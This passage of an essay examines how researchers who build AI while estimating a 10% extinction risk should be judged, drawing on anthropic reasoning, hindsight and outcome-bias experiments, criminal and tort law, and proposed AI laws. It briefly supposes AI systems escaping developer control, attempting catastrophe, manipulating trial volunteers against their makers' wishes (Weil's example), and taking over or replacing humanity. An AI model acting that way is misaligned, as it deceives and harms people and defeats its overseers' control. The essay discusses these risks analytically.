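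Some writers think survivors can't learn even this much. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record makes the deadliest catastrophes look rarer than they are, because nobody can find a catastrophe in their past that would have prevented them from existing. In their simplest example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each million years, and people have a 10% chance of surviving one.

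Of a thousand such planets, about 500 will have had no eruption after a million years. The other 500 will have had one, and people will have survived on only 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. Scientists who relied on these planets' records would put the chance of an eruption at about 9% when it was 50%, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the eruptions, the worse the underestimate. If nobody ever survived one, no inhabited planet would have an eruption in its past, however likely eruptions were. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that "we should have no confidence" in estimates drawn from history for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

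They focus on natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but also list AI among the threats to humanity's existence. Applied to the two camps of experts, their reasoning would mean that survival is no evidence for either camp. Anyone alive to compare the 1% with the 20% would have to find that humanity survived, so the odds stay even. This holds only for extinction, because if AI took permanent control but left people alive, those people could see that the optimists had been wrong.

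Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that all this is a mistake, and that a long history without fatal disasters is evidence that they are rare. Thomas imagines a Martian, whose existence doesn't depend on Earth's volcanoes, studying our planet's history. The Martian could have found that life on Earth had died out, so it can surely treat life's survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are uncommon. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence about volcanoes. The human could not have found that life had died out, but what we ought to believe depends on the evidence we have, not on what other evidence we might have had.

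Thomas thinks the mistake is to neglect how unlikely it is that a dangerous planet survives for long. A record of one eruption in eleven periods of a million years is typical of what survivors would find on a planet where the chance of an eruption in each period is one half. But only about one such planet in 700 still has people on it after eleven periods, compared with 39% of planets where the chance is one in eleven. Survivors on the safer planets would usually find even fewer eruptions than one in eleven periods, which pulls the estimate back up somewhat. Overall, the record favours a chance of one in eleven over a chance of one half by about 72 to one, so the frequency people observe is a fair guide to the danger.

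Thomas's argument is persuasive, since it is hard to see what the Martian knows about volcanoes that the human doesn't. Thomas acknowledges that one assumption is open to dispute, namely that people should match their beliefs to the known chances in the ordinary way even when the outcome affects how many people ever exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world deny this. The dispute makes little difference after a single gamble, when the optimists' chance of being right is 55% if Thomas is correct and 50% if the anthropic shadow is real. After ten gambles that each carried the risk the camps had estimated, these figures would be 89% and 50%.

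Survivors could learn more from disasters that didn't kill everyone. Ćirković and his co-authors suggest that scientists could partly correct the record of asteroid craters by extrapolating from the smaller ones, since those impacts left observers alive to count them. The equivalent for AI would be a system that escaped its developers' control for a day, or one that tried to cause a catastrophe and failed. Many such near misses would be strong evidence against Farid's 0.1%, even if everyone survived.

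## Experiments on how people blame after the fact

Anyone who judges Ben decades from now will know that humanity survived. Psychologists have studied for fifty years how such knowledge affects people's judgments. Many arguments about moral luck start from the claim that nearly everyone would blame Ana more than Ben, and experiments can test this claim. They can't settle whether Ana deserves more blame, because most people could be wrong about that.

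### Why what happened comes to look likely

Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* is the classic work on hindsight bias. The online essay *Hindsight bias* describes one task from this early research, in which five groups of students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Four of the groups also heard how it ended, each with a different ending: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. All five groups then said how likely they would have considered each outcome.

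Fischhoff found that people told that an event had happened thought it had been more likely beforehand, even when the event was improbable or the report was false. They also overestimated how much they would have known without being told, and how much other people had known.

This matters for blame because missing a danger seems inexcusable once the danger looks obvious. In a later commentary, also called *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff says he was strongly influenced by a history of Pearl Harbor, which described how people blamed the American naval commander for missing signals buried in noise. Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, suspect that the same bias affected an Italian court that convicted a group of earthquake experts in 2012. If anyone survived to investigate Ana's company, they would see every worried memo in its files as a clear warning, while people in Ben's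 world would see the same memos as needless alarm.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the original 1975 experiment. Chen and colleagues found the bias in 2021 with 890 participants, but the other two attempts failed, including one in 2025 by Seda and colleagues, who concluded that the experiment replicates poorly. The failures are a reason not to rely on that experiment alone, but they are weaker evidence against the bias itself, which later researchers have found with other materials.

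### Rating a decision by how it turned out

Hindsight bias changes how likely an outcome seems, but people also judge a decision by its result when they know the exact odds. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions and monetary gambles, such as a surgeon's choice to attempt an operation with a known chance of success. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better, or the person as more competent, when the outcome was good.

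One of these studies had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 and again found that people rated a decision more highly when it succeeded. Some related findings are less secure. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm an earlier result that chance outcomes affected how ethical people considered a decision.

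If Baron and Hershey's finding applies here, agreeing on the risk won't be enough to make later judgments of Ben fair. Someone could accept that 10% was the right estimate and still think his decision was more sensible because nothing went wrong.

### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, tested whether outcomes affect some moral judgments more than others. In one story, a sculpture student welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether the student thought the heat would burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. The eight combinations, each repeated in eight settings, gave 64 stories. For each kind of question, 160 people read eight stories each and answered on a seven-point scale. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each factor explained.

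| Question | What she believed | What she wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Harm hardly affected how wrong people thought the act was, but it considerably affected blame and punishment. Cushman explains this by proposing that people judge in two ways. They start from an action and ask what the person had in mind, which mostly determines how wrong they think it was. They also start from a harm and look for who caused it, which adds to blame and punishment.

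The 22% is the share of the variation in blame ratings that the outcome explained across stories in which beliefs and desires varied too. It isn't the share of anyone's deserved blame that comes from the outcome. Ana and Ben had the same beliefs and desires, so if people who knew this blamed Ana more, the outcome would have to explain the whole difference. Given Cushman's results, we might expect people to say that Ana and Ben acted about equally wrongly but that Ana deserves more blame.

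In a further experiment, Cushman changed the harmless ending so that the partner lets go of the metal in time, then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned. People blamed the student less in this version than when nobody got hurt, apparently because they could see that something else had caused the injury. If a rival company's AI took permanent control but left people alive, the survivors might likewise blame Ben less than if no catastrophe had happened.

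### One story or two

Philosophers usually describe people like Ana and Ben side by side, but in ordinary life we see only one of them. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), tested whether this difference affects how people blame.

In the main story, a mother is running a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings, so she tells him to stand by the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. In one version she returns to find him drowned, and in the other he is standing where she left him. When 196 people each read only one version, those who read about the drowning blamed the mother more. The gap between the average ratings was 0.39 standard deviations for blame and 0.79 for punishment. By convention, psychologists call a gap of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

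Another 95 people read both versions. Of these, 87% gave the two mothers the same rating for blame and 89% for wrongness, but only 64% for punishment. Kneer and Machery then tried a story about a toymaker who uses paint from a supplier with a history of lead contamination without having it tested. Either three children die of lead poisoning or the paint turns out to be safe. Of the 320 people who read both endings, 83% blamed the lucky and unlucky toymakers equally and 55% would have punished them equally.

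Kneer and Machery asked 566 people further questions to find out why people who read only one story judge the unlucky mother more harshly. Those who read that the child drowned put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he was fine. They were also more inclined to say that the mother *should* have believed an accident was likely, which amounts to calling her negligent, but no more inclined to say that she had known or believed it was. In the toymaker story, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on blame once Kneer and Machery took these judgments of probability and negligence into account, though it still had a large effect on punishment.

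Kneer and Machery attribute the higher estimate to hindsight bias and regard it as a mistake. But it could be reasonable, since a drowning is some evidence that it was dangerous to leave the child. A rational reader could also treat the two mothers alike after reading both stories, because that reader has the same evidence about the risk each mother took. So the difference between reading one story and reading both doesn't by itself prove bias. Baron and Hershey's studies are better evidence of bias, because their participants already had all the information the decision maker had.

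People may also care whether someone turned out to be right. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* describes a similar bath story by psychologist Liane Young. Even when the boy came to no harm, people blamed his father more if he had mistakenly believed his son would stay out of the tub. A catastrophe might therefore damage Farid's reputation more than Ben's, because Farid had been almost certain it wouldn't happen.

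### Whether ordinary morality accepts luck in results

Kneer and Machery argue that Nagel's problem hardly arises, because most people don't think the unlucky driver is more to blame than the lucky one. When they asked about two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind, with only chance making one outcome worse, 83% of participants agreed that both are equally blameworthy. If they are right, a philosopher can't assume that common sense supports blaming Ana more.

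One possible reply is that people may blame the two mothers equally because reading the stories side by side makes any difference in their answers look arbitrary. That may be so, but noticing that a difference would be arbitrary is also a large part of thinking carefully about such cases.

Another reply is that Cushman found that outcomes substantially affect blame. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. Cushman asked how much blame a person *deserves*, while Kneer and Machery asked how *blameworthy* the person is, and they mention unpublished findings that outcomes affect answers about "blame" more. To blame something can mean only that it caused a bad outcome, as when someone blames the rain for a cancelled picnic. Cushman doubts that this sense of the word explains his results, because judgments about punishment showed the same pattern, and "punish" has no purely causal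 sense.

The best evidence that people accept moral luck in results is that roughly half of those who compared the two toymakers would have punished them differently. But people can have reasons for punishing that have little to do with what someone deserves, such as deterring others. For the same reason, the law is a poor guide to popular views of blame.

The experiments count against one argument for resultant moral luck, the appeal to what everybody supposedly thinks. They also weaken the intuitive appeal of Tiffany's claim that harm makes an act more wrong, since 89% of the people who compared the two mothers thought their acts equally wrong. Tiffany could still be correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even a complete psychological explanation of our intuitions would leave philosophical work to do.

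### What reduces the effect

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants, run partly to find out how to correct the effect of outcomes on people's judgments. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she spends money on the workers' kitchens instead of flood barriers. Participants read either that the river stayed low or that a sudden downpour flooded the houses and killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely, judged the farmer more negligent and blamed her more.

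The researchers tried three remedies. Some participants estimated the chance of a flood before learning what happened. Others read both endings and then learned which was real. A third group learned that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The table shows, in standard deviations, the gap in ratings between people who learned of the deaths and those who learned that there was no flood.

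| Remedy | Blame, without and with the remedy | Punishment, without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the risk first | 0.70 → 0.56 | 1.18 → 0.83 |
| Reading both endings | 0.94 → 0.48 | 1.22 → 0.44 |
| Hearing the expert's figure | 0.70 → 0.38 | 1.18 → 0.63 |

Kneer and Skoczeń combined these results with those for a second story, about a man who speeds through a junction to test a repaired car. Across both stories, estimating the risk first did not significantly reduce the effect on blame, but the other two remedies did. Neither of those two completely removed the effect from the flood story, and more than half of the people who heard the expert's figure still put the chance of a flood above 5%.

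These results suggest that anyone who judges AI researchers later should settle on a probability before considering the outcome, and should start from estimates that well-informed people wrote down at the time. A historian in 2060 will already know what happened, and even people who made their own estimate before learning the outcome were not much fairer afterwards. It would also help to record what each estimate covered, such as a single model or the whole enterprise.

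But the flood story had only one expert, and AI experts disagree. A historian could make Ben look like an alarmist by quoting only Farid's 0.1%, or make Farid look like a fool by quoting only the most pessimistic researchers. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that expert testimony has such a strong effect that courts should be careful about which experts they hear. The historian should likewise decide which estimates count, and why, without choosing the ones that the outcome seems to confirm.

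The historian could also use the remedy of considering both endings. After judging Ben, they could ask whether they would judge him the same way if AI had replaced humanity. If not, they would need to explain what justifies the difference, since Ben would have made the same choice on the same evidence.

### Leniency after a good outcome

Experiments on outcome effects could show that the unlucky get more blame than they deserve, which is the usual concern, or equally that the lucky get less. Kneer and Machery measured the difference in how people judged the two mothers, which is consistent with either.

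When the risk is extinction, excessive leniency is the greater worry, because only survivors can look back on the gamble. If they are like Fischhoff's students, they will think survival was likely all along, and they may conclude that Ben was never reckless.

Praise could increase this leniency. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that people blame someone much less for a harm beyond their control, but don't reduce praise in the same way for a benefit beyond their control. If AI went on to cure most diseases, the public might give Ben full credit for a result he could only hope for, and forget that he risked their lives.

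### From a bathtub to the whole world

Findings from short stories about baths, toys and floods may not carry over to a risk that faces an entire civilisation. The most important difference is what the characters believed. The mother, the toymaker and the farmer all thought that no harm would come, so readers had to judge whether they should have known better, and the outcome affected blame mostly by changing that judgement. Ana and Ben put the risk at 10% and went ahead, so observers have less to infer about what they should have known. If the same pattern holds, learning of a catastrophe would increase people's blame for Greta, who never looked into the danger, more than their blame for Ana.

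The size of the harm may have the opposite effect. Kupfer and colleagues report that people blame the same reckless act more when it causes severe harm than when it causes minor harm. Replacement would be far worse than one drowning or three poisonings, so outrage could keep people from thinking carefully about probabilities. But people might find eight billion deaths too abstract to feel much about. We can't tell which is more likely from studies in which at most three people die.

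The stories are also much simpler than a real case would be, with one person, one decision and an obvious cause. Kupfer and colleagues point out that real wrongdoing is often ambiguous, and that tracing a harm through a complicated chain of causes takes mental effort. When people are distracted or under pressure, they judge accidental harms more harshly. A public trying to follow thousands of contributors at rival companies might blame whoever was most visible.

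Political loyalties could also affect blame. In an American study that Kupfer and colleagues describe, strong partisans gave less weight to a good excuse when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. If AI became a partisan issue, people might forgive or condemn Ben depending on which side they thought he was on. Kneer and Machery recruited all their participants in the United States, but most of the people Ana and Ben put at risk live elsewhere. Kneer and Machery say that researchers should test whether their findings hold in other cultures and languages.

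## How law treats risks that come to nothing

Courts, like the people in these experiments, usually judge a risky decision after learning how it turned out. A criminal court can punish someone for a danger that never led to harm, which fits the risk-imposition view, but the sentence is usually lighter than if the harm had happened, as the outcome-based view would suggest. The outcome matters even more in private lawsuits, because a person who has suffered no damage can rarely win anything.

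### Attempts and reckless endangerment

*§ 27.02 General Principles*, part of a treatise on American criminal law, explains that at common law an attempt was only a misdemeanour, even if the attempted crime was a felony. An attempted felony is now a felony too, but typically a less serious one than the completed crime. In New York, an attempt at one of the most serious felonies usually falls into a lower class than the felony itself, although Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 110.05* lists exceptions such as first-degree murder.

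The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, gives luck a smaller role. Under section 5.05, an attempt has the same grade as the crime attempted, except that an attempt at a first-degree felony, the most serious kind, is a second-degree felony. Murder is a first-degree felony, so a gunman who misses still commits a lesser crime than one who kills. *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, from the same treatise, attributes the near-equal grading to the drafters' focus on how dangerous the offender is, since a bad shot may be as dangerous as a good one. Hawaii adopted equal grading in 1972, and the commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Grading of criminal attempt* likewise makes an exception for murder.

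Ben did not try to kill anyone, so the rules on recklessness are more relevant to him, and the outcome matters much more under those rules. Section 211.2 of the Code makes it a misdemeanour to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury", even if nobody is hurt. Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.20* sets out a similar offence in New York, also a misdemeanour. Section 220.2 of the Code deals separately with catastrophes such as floods, explosions and releases of poison gas.

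| What the person did | Crime under the Code if the harm happens | Crime if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to kill someone | murder (first-degree felony) | attempted murder (second-degree felony) |
| Recklessly risked a death, with extreme indifference to human life | murder (first-degree felony) | reckless endangerment (misdemeanour) |
| Recklessly risked a death in other ways | manslaughter (second-degree felony) | reckless endangerment (misdemeanour) |
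| Recklessly risked a catastrophe | causing catastrophe (third-degree felony) | risking catastrophe (misdemeanour) |
| Negligently risked a death | negligent homicide (third-degree felony) | no general offence |

Good luck therefore lowers a would-be murderer's crime by one grade, but it can lower a reckless person's crime from the most serious grade to a misdemeanour. If a court found that Ana and Ben had both shown extreme indifference to human life, Ana would be guilty of murder and Ben of a crime graded the same as simple assault. The Code limits the fine for a misdemeanour to $1,000 or double the offender's gain from the crime, and for a well-paid researcher the second amount could be far higher.

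### Whether luck should shorten a sentence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who asked in 1968 why a criminal should be punished less because his crime happened to fail, when he may be "equally dangerous and equally wicked". The philosopher David Lewis looks for an answer in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill. Dee hits and is executed for murder, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. Lewis argues that they deserve the same punishment and are equally dangerous to the public. He also argues that Dum did what the law is meant to deter just as much as Dee did, since anyone who chooses to attempt a murder also chooses to try to succeed.

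Lewis considers several defences of punishing successful crimes more than failed attempts, and finds them all inadequate. One is that a criminal who has failed once needs a reason not to try again, but courts could provide that reason by punishing two attempts more than one. Another is that success is evidence of a more wholehearted attempt. Lewis agrees that wholehearted attempts deserve more punishment, but thinks success is very unreliable evidence of them. If older criminals were usually more wholehearted, age might be better evidence, yet nobody would think it just to lengthen sentences according to age.

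Lewis then proposes his own defence. He imagines a system in which everyone who attempts murder draws straws on the steps of the gallows, and those who draw a short straw die while the rest go free. In one sense they all receive the same punishment, a risk of death, which is also what they imposed on their victims. Lewis suggests that existing law is a disguised lottery of this kind, except that the draw takes place during the attempt, when chance helps decide whether the victim dies. Armies once did something similar openly, executing one in ten soldiers of a mutinous regiment. He thinks this defence is better than the others but probably not good enough, because it is hard to believe that an open lottery would be just, and the disguised one is no better.

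Ana and Ben would have entered the same lottery, with a one-in-ten chance of losing. But if losing means that everyone dies, courts can only try the winners and can never impose the heavier penalty. Matching the punishment to the risk would require an open draw, with a one-in-ten chance of the heavier penalty, held before anybody knew what AI would do.

The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan would remove luck from criminal law. As *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck* explains, every offence in their ideal code would consist of attempting a harm or recklessly risking one, with no separate crime of causing it. They argue that nobody has shown why outcomes should matter, and that making them matter creates insoluble problems about causation. Those problems would be severe for Ana, because a court would have to decide which of 10,000 contributors caused the catastrophe. Under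 their code, a prosecutor could charge her with the same crime as Ben without settling that question.

Michael Moore, who accepts moral luck in results, thinks a killer deserves more punishment than someone who tried to kill and failed. He argues that people who appeal to the control principle confuse having *no* control over a result with lacking *complete* control. A gunman can't stop his victim from stumbling out of the way, but he can prevent the death by not firing. This argument is less persuasive in Ana's case, because the catastrophe might well have happened even if she had resigned.

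Andrew Simester takes a position between these. He would convict Dee of murder and Dum only of attempted murder, so that the name of each crime reflects what happened, but he thinks they are equally blameworthy and, other things being equal, deserve the same sentence. He thinks blameworthiness depends on how badly a person responded to the reasons against acting, which is settled by the time they act. On this view, Ana would be guilty of a worse crime than Ben but would not deserve a longer sentence. Moore would disagree, but he could still deny that Ben's crime should be a misdemeanour by holding that Ana is only slightly more to blame.

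### Proposed crimes against humanity's survival

Legislators wrote the existing endangerment offences with cars, guns and chemicals in mind. In *Endangering Humanity*, McKinnon (2017) proposes an international crime of postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

The conduct element of postericide is creating or worsening an "extinction mechanism", a process that could quickly reduce the world's population or kill everyone within a short time. A small population alone doesn't put humanity near extinction. If only a few thousand people were left but a benign AI reliably helped them have healthy children, there would be no extinction mechanism. McKinnon expects that usually only states or large companies could commit postericide. International courts try individuals, so prosecutors would need rules for deciding which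 individuals are responsible for what a company did.

The mental element is intention or recklessness. In McKinnon's terms, a person who aims to put others in danger attacks them, and a reckless person endangers them. She describes the reckless person as conscious that the danger is impermissible, which is more than being aware of a risk. If courts took this literally, Ben could escape conviction by sincerely believing that his gamble was justified. The mental element would still be broader than that of existing international crimes, which McKinnon says all require intention.

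She relies on the philosopher Henry Shue for the threshold of danger. He thinks we should disregard exact probabilities above some minimal level if three conditions hold. The possible loss must be massive. It must be significantly likely, meaning that we understand well how it would come about and the conditions for it are building up. And preventing it must not take too many resources, given the size of the loss and the other demands on them.

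Postericide would not require a catastrophe, for the same reason that drunk driving is a crime even on an empty road. Lawmakers set a blood alcohol limit by looking at how often drivers at different levels kill people and deciding how much risk is acceptable. A prosecutor then has to prove only that a driver was over the limit, even if that driver was quite safe. Similarly, a prosecutor in a postericide case would have to show that the defendant's conduct was of a type that creates or worsens an extinction mechanism. McKinnon concedes that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment, although torture is already a crime regardless of its consequences.

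This proposal is hard to apply to AI. McKinnon lists AI among the technological dangers for which we have much less evidence and reliable theory than we have for global warming or nuclear winter, so it may not meet Shue's condition that we understand the mechanism well. Lawmakers also have no record of past accidents to base a limit on. Postericide covers only extinction, so it would not apply to people who risked a permanent AI takeover that left everyone alive. McKinnon also admits that the law might backfire, because the rich and powerful people it threatened might hide what they were doing and so increase the danger.

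Ecocide, which an international panel of lawyers proposed in 2021 as a new crime for the International Criminal Court, would also require no actual harm. The panel's definition, reproduced by the Promise Institute for Human Rights, covers "unlawful or wanton acts" by someone who knows the acts have a "substantial likelihood" of causing severe environmental damage that is either widespread or long-term. An act is wanton if the person recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits.

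The panel counts grave effects on human life as severe damage, so a prosecutor could try to apply the definition to AI. Ben's 10% estimate would be good evidence that he knew of a substantial likelihood of such damage. But building AI is generally lawful, so the prosecutor would have to prove that Ben acted wantonly. His lawyers could cite Bostrom's calculation that the average person stands to gain more than a thousand years of life. The court would have to decide whether that benefit is realistic and whether the possible damage is clearly excessive in relation to it.

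A proposed crime of omnicide is narrower than either of these. It would cover the intentional destruction of humanity and would be distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity. The argument for its urgency is that new technologies could enable many states and smaller groups to cause extinction. Iris, who joined an AI company because she wanted AI to replace humanity, has the required intention if she wants people to die out. Ben lacks that intention, however large a risk he accepts.

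### What a prosecutor would have to prove about Ben

The nearest existing offence may be the one described in New Jersey Courts' jury instruction *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005). A person commits it by recklessly creating a risk of widespread injury, "even if no such injury or damage occurs". Serious injury to five people is enough to count as widespread. The defendant must have consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a reasonable person would behave in the same situation.

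Ben's awareness would be the easiest element to prove. Jurors may infer a defendant's state of mind from words and conduct, and Ben told people he put the risk at 10%. Farid was also aware of a risk, though he could argue that 0.1% is not substantial. Greta did not consciously disregard any risk, so the jury would have to acquit her. If prosecutors brought such cases, companies would soon advise staff to stop writing down their estimates, and historians would lose some of the best evidence of what people believed at the time.

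The prosecutor would find it harder to prove beyond reasonable doubt that there was a substantial risk at all. If someone plays Russian roulette with a stranger, the police can show the jury the bullet. In Ben's trial, the jury would hear from experts whose estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a hundred or more. The prosecutor could reply that even Farid's 0.1% is substantial when eight billion lives are at stake. The Model Penal Code avoids this difficulty for guns by presuming danger and recklessness when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, even if they believed it was unloaded. Legislators have not written a similar presumption for AI.

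The prosecutor also has to show that Ben himself created the risk, but his share of the 10% may be only one chance in 100,000. A conspiracy charge wouldn't help much, because the Code requires a conspirator to have the purpose of promoting the crime, including its result, and Ben hoped there would be no catastrophe. Prosecutors would have a better case against an executive who decided to train or release a model despite the same estimate.

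The hardest element to prove is probably the gross departure from reasonable conduct. Ben did a legal job that thousands of educated people also do, with the approval of investors and governments. Jurors might still think that no reasonable person takes a one-in-ten chance with everyone's life, whatever their colleagues do. But if even one juror accepted that the work might prevent a worse danger, the jury could not convict him.

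### Charging for the risk in smaller accidents

Nobody in Ben's world could successfully sue him for negligence merely because he had put them at risk. A claimant has to prove that the defendant's carelessness caused some damage, because courts award money to make up for that damage. For the same reason, drivers who text at the wheel and hit nobody usually owe no compensation.

Negligence law can also fail people whom AI does injure. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts usually ask only whether someone carried out an activity carefully. If he hits a pedestrian with his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI company had tested its model in the usual ways. It would be unlikely to ask whether the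 company should have built the model at all, which is the question that matters most for Ana and Ben.

Weil's first remedy is strict liability, which already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, because these activities are dangerous even when people are careful. He wants courts to treat the most advanced AI the same way. But this leaves out the worst cases, because no one can sue after human extinction, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company and exhaust any insurance policy. Once a possible harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even larger.

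So Weil proposes that courts charge for such uninsurable risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In his example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to recruit volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation for the injuries, because a system that deceives people against its makers' wishes might have done something far worse.

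The scheme depends on small accidents being much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 "warning shots" for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times as large as the most a company could insure against. With only ten warning shots, the limit falls to ten times. Even 1,000 times is much too low for extinction. At $10 million per life, the loss of eight billion people comes to $80 quadrillion, so the damages for each of 1,000 warning shots would have to be $80 trillion. A company that could pay at most $100 billion would cover 1/800 of that.

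American courts could not easily adopt the scheme under current law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a longer law review article, explains that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and that no court has based them on harms that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely to make the change. A reader of the summary worried that companies would learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil agreed this could happen, and said the damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is connected to the large risk.

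Luck would still decide who pays, because if two companies ran the same risk of extinction and only one had a small accident, the other would owe nothing. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance depends less on luck, because a company would have to find an insurer willing to cover it before it trained or released a dangerous model. Both measures are meant to give companies a reason to be careful. They don't settle how blameworthy anyone is, and Ben's employer would pay rather than Ben himself.

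### What the AI laws of 2025 and 2026 punish

Neither of the two American state laws aimed at catastrophic AI risk makes creating that risk an offence in itself. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), both define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they manage such risks and report serious safety incidents. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each in California, and in New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

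New York came close to going further. The law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Lawmakers removed the prohibition in March 2026. A company could now apparently publish its safety procedures, truthfully report a 10% risk of catastrophe and release its model without breaking either law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is stricter because it requires companies with the most capable models to reduce systemic risks as well as assess them. But it does not make endangering humanity a crime for which Ben could go to prison.

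OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) describes a bill, not yet enacted, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. As with a drunk-driving law, a prosecutor would have to prove that someone had done what the law prohibits, in this case developing a certain kind of system, but not how likely it was to kill anyone.

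### Trials after a disaster that people survive

In her 2026 essay *Holly's basilisk*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, predicts that the lack of a specific law will not protect AI developers for long. She imagines a disaster large enough to frighten the public but small enough for humanity to survive. Once a 10% chance of extinction "suddenly feels real", she expects people to demand trials of those responsible, perhaps in Berkeley. In her view, the companies have been providing evidence against themselves by warning of the danger while continuing the work. She expects them to plead that a competitor would otherwise have done the same, and thinks survivors will find this no better than the plea of following orders.

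The obvious objection is that courts may not punish people for something that was legal when they did it, a principle known as *nullum crimen sine lege* (no crime without a law). It protects people from governments that decide afterwards whom to punish, and it lets people find out what the law is so they can obey it. The United States Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal laws, and the International Criminal Court can convict people only of acts that were crimes within its jurisdiction when they committed them. So even if states made postericide a crime under the court's jurisdiction next year, it could not convict Ben of postericide for work he did this year.

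Elmore replies that defendants at the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders raised the same objection, and that the judges convicted them although "crimes against humanity" was a new idea. But the precedent is weaker than she suggests, because only the label was new. The mass murders it covered were already crimes in practically every legal system, and nobody could have thought otherwise. Training an AI model, by contrast, is a legal occupation that governments encourage.

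But prosecutors might not need a new crime. If an AI system killed a thousand people because its developers had been reckless, those developers could already face charges of manslaughter or even murder. The objection to retroactive punishment would matter only if a court also wanted to punish them for the billions of deaths that might have followed, or to punish people at other companies whose systems had hurt nobody. Existing endangerment laws might apply to some of these people, but a prosecutor would have to prove the same elements that would be so difficult to prove against Ben.

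A reader of Elmore's essay accepts that the outcome would determine how the public treats the developers. If a pause comes soon, the reader expects the leaders and employees of AI companies to become heroes and "get away with everything they did". If their recklessness first causes a catastrophe that people survive, the reader would be in the streets demanding an international tribunal. Some of this difference could be fair, since people who choose to stop have behaved better than people who don't. But if a government imposed the pause on companies that would have carried on, their employees would owe their reputations to luck. Ben would also be in a better legal position than a rival whose equally dangerous system happened to fail first, even if both had written down the same 10% on the same day.

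## Scientists who went ahead after estimating a catastrophic risk

Before AI researchers, physicists asked whether their own work might kill everyone and then carried on with it. They did so with the atomic bomb in 1942 and with particle colliders around 2000. Because the world survived, they are in Ben's position, except that we can examine their calculations.

### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

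The question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere first came up at a small meeting on bomb design in Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. Teller pointed out that air is mostly nitrogen, and that two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. An atomic explosion might heat the air enough to start this reaction, which would then spread across the planet by heating the air around it.

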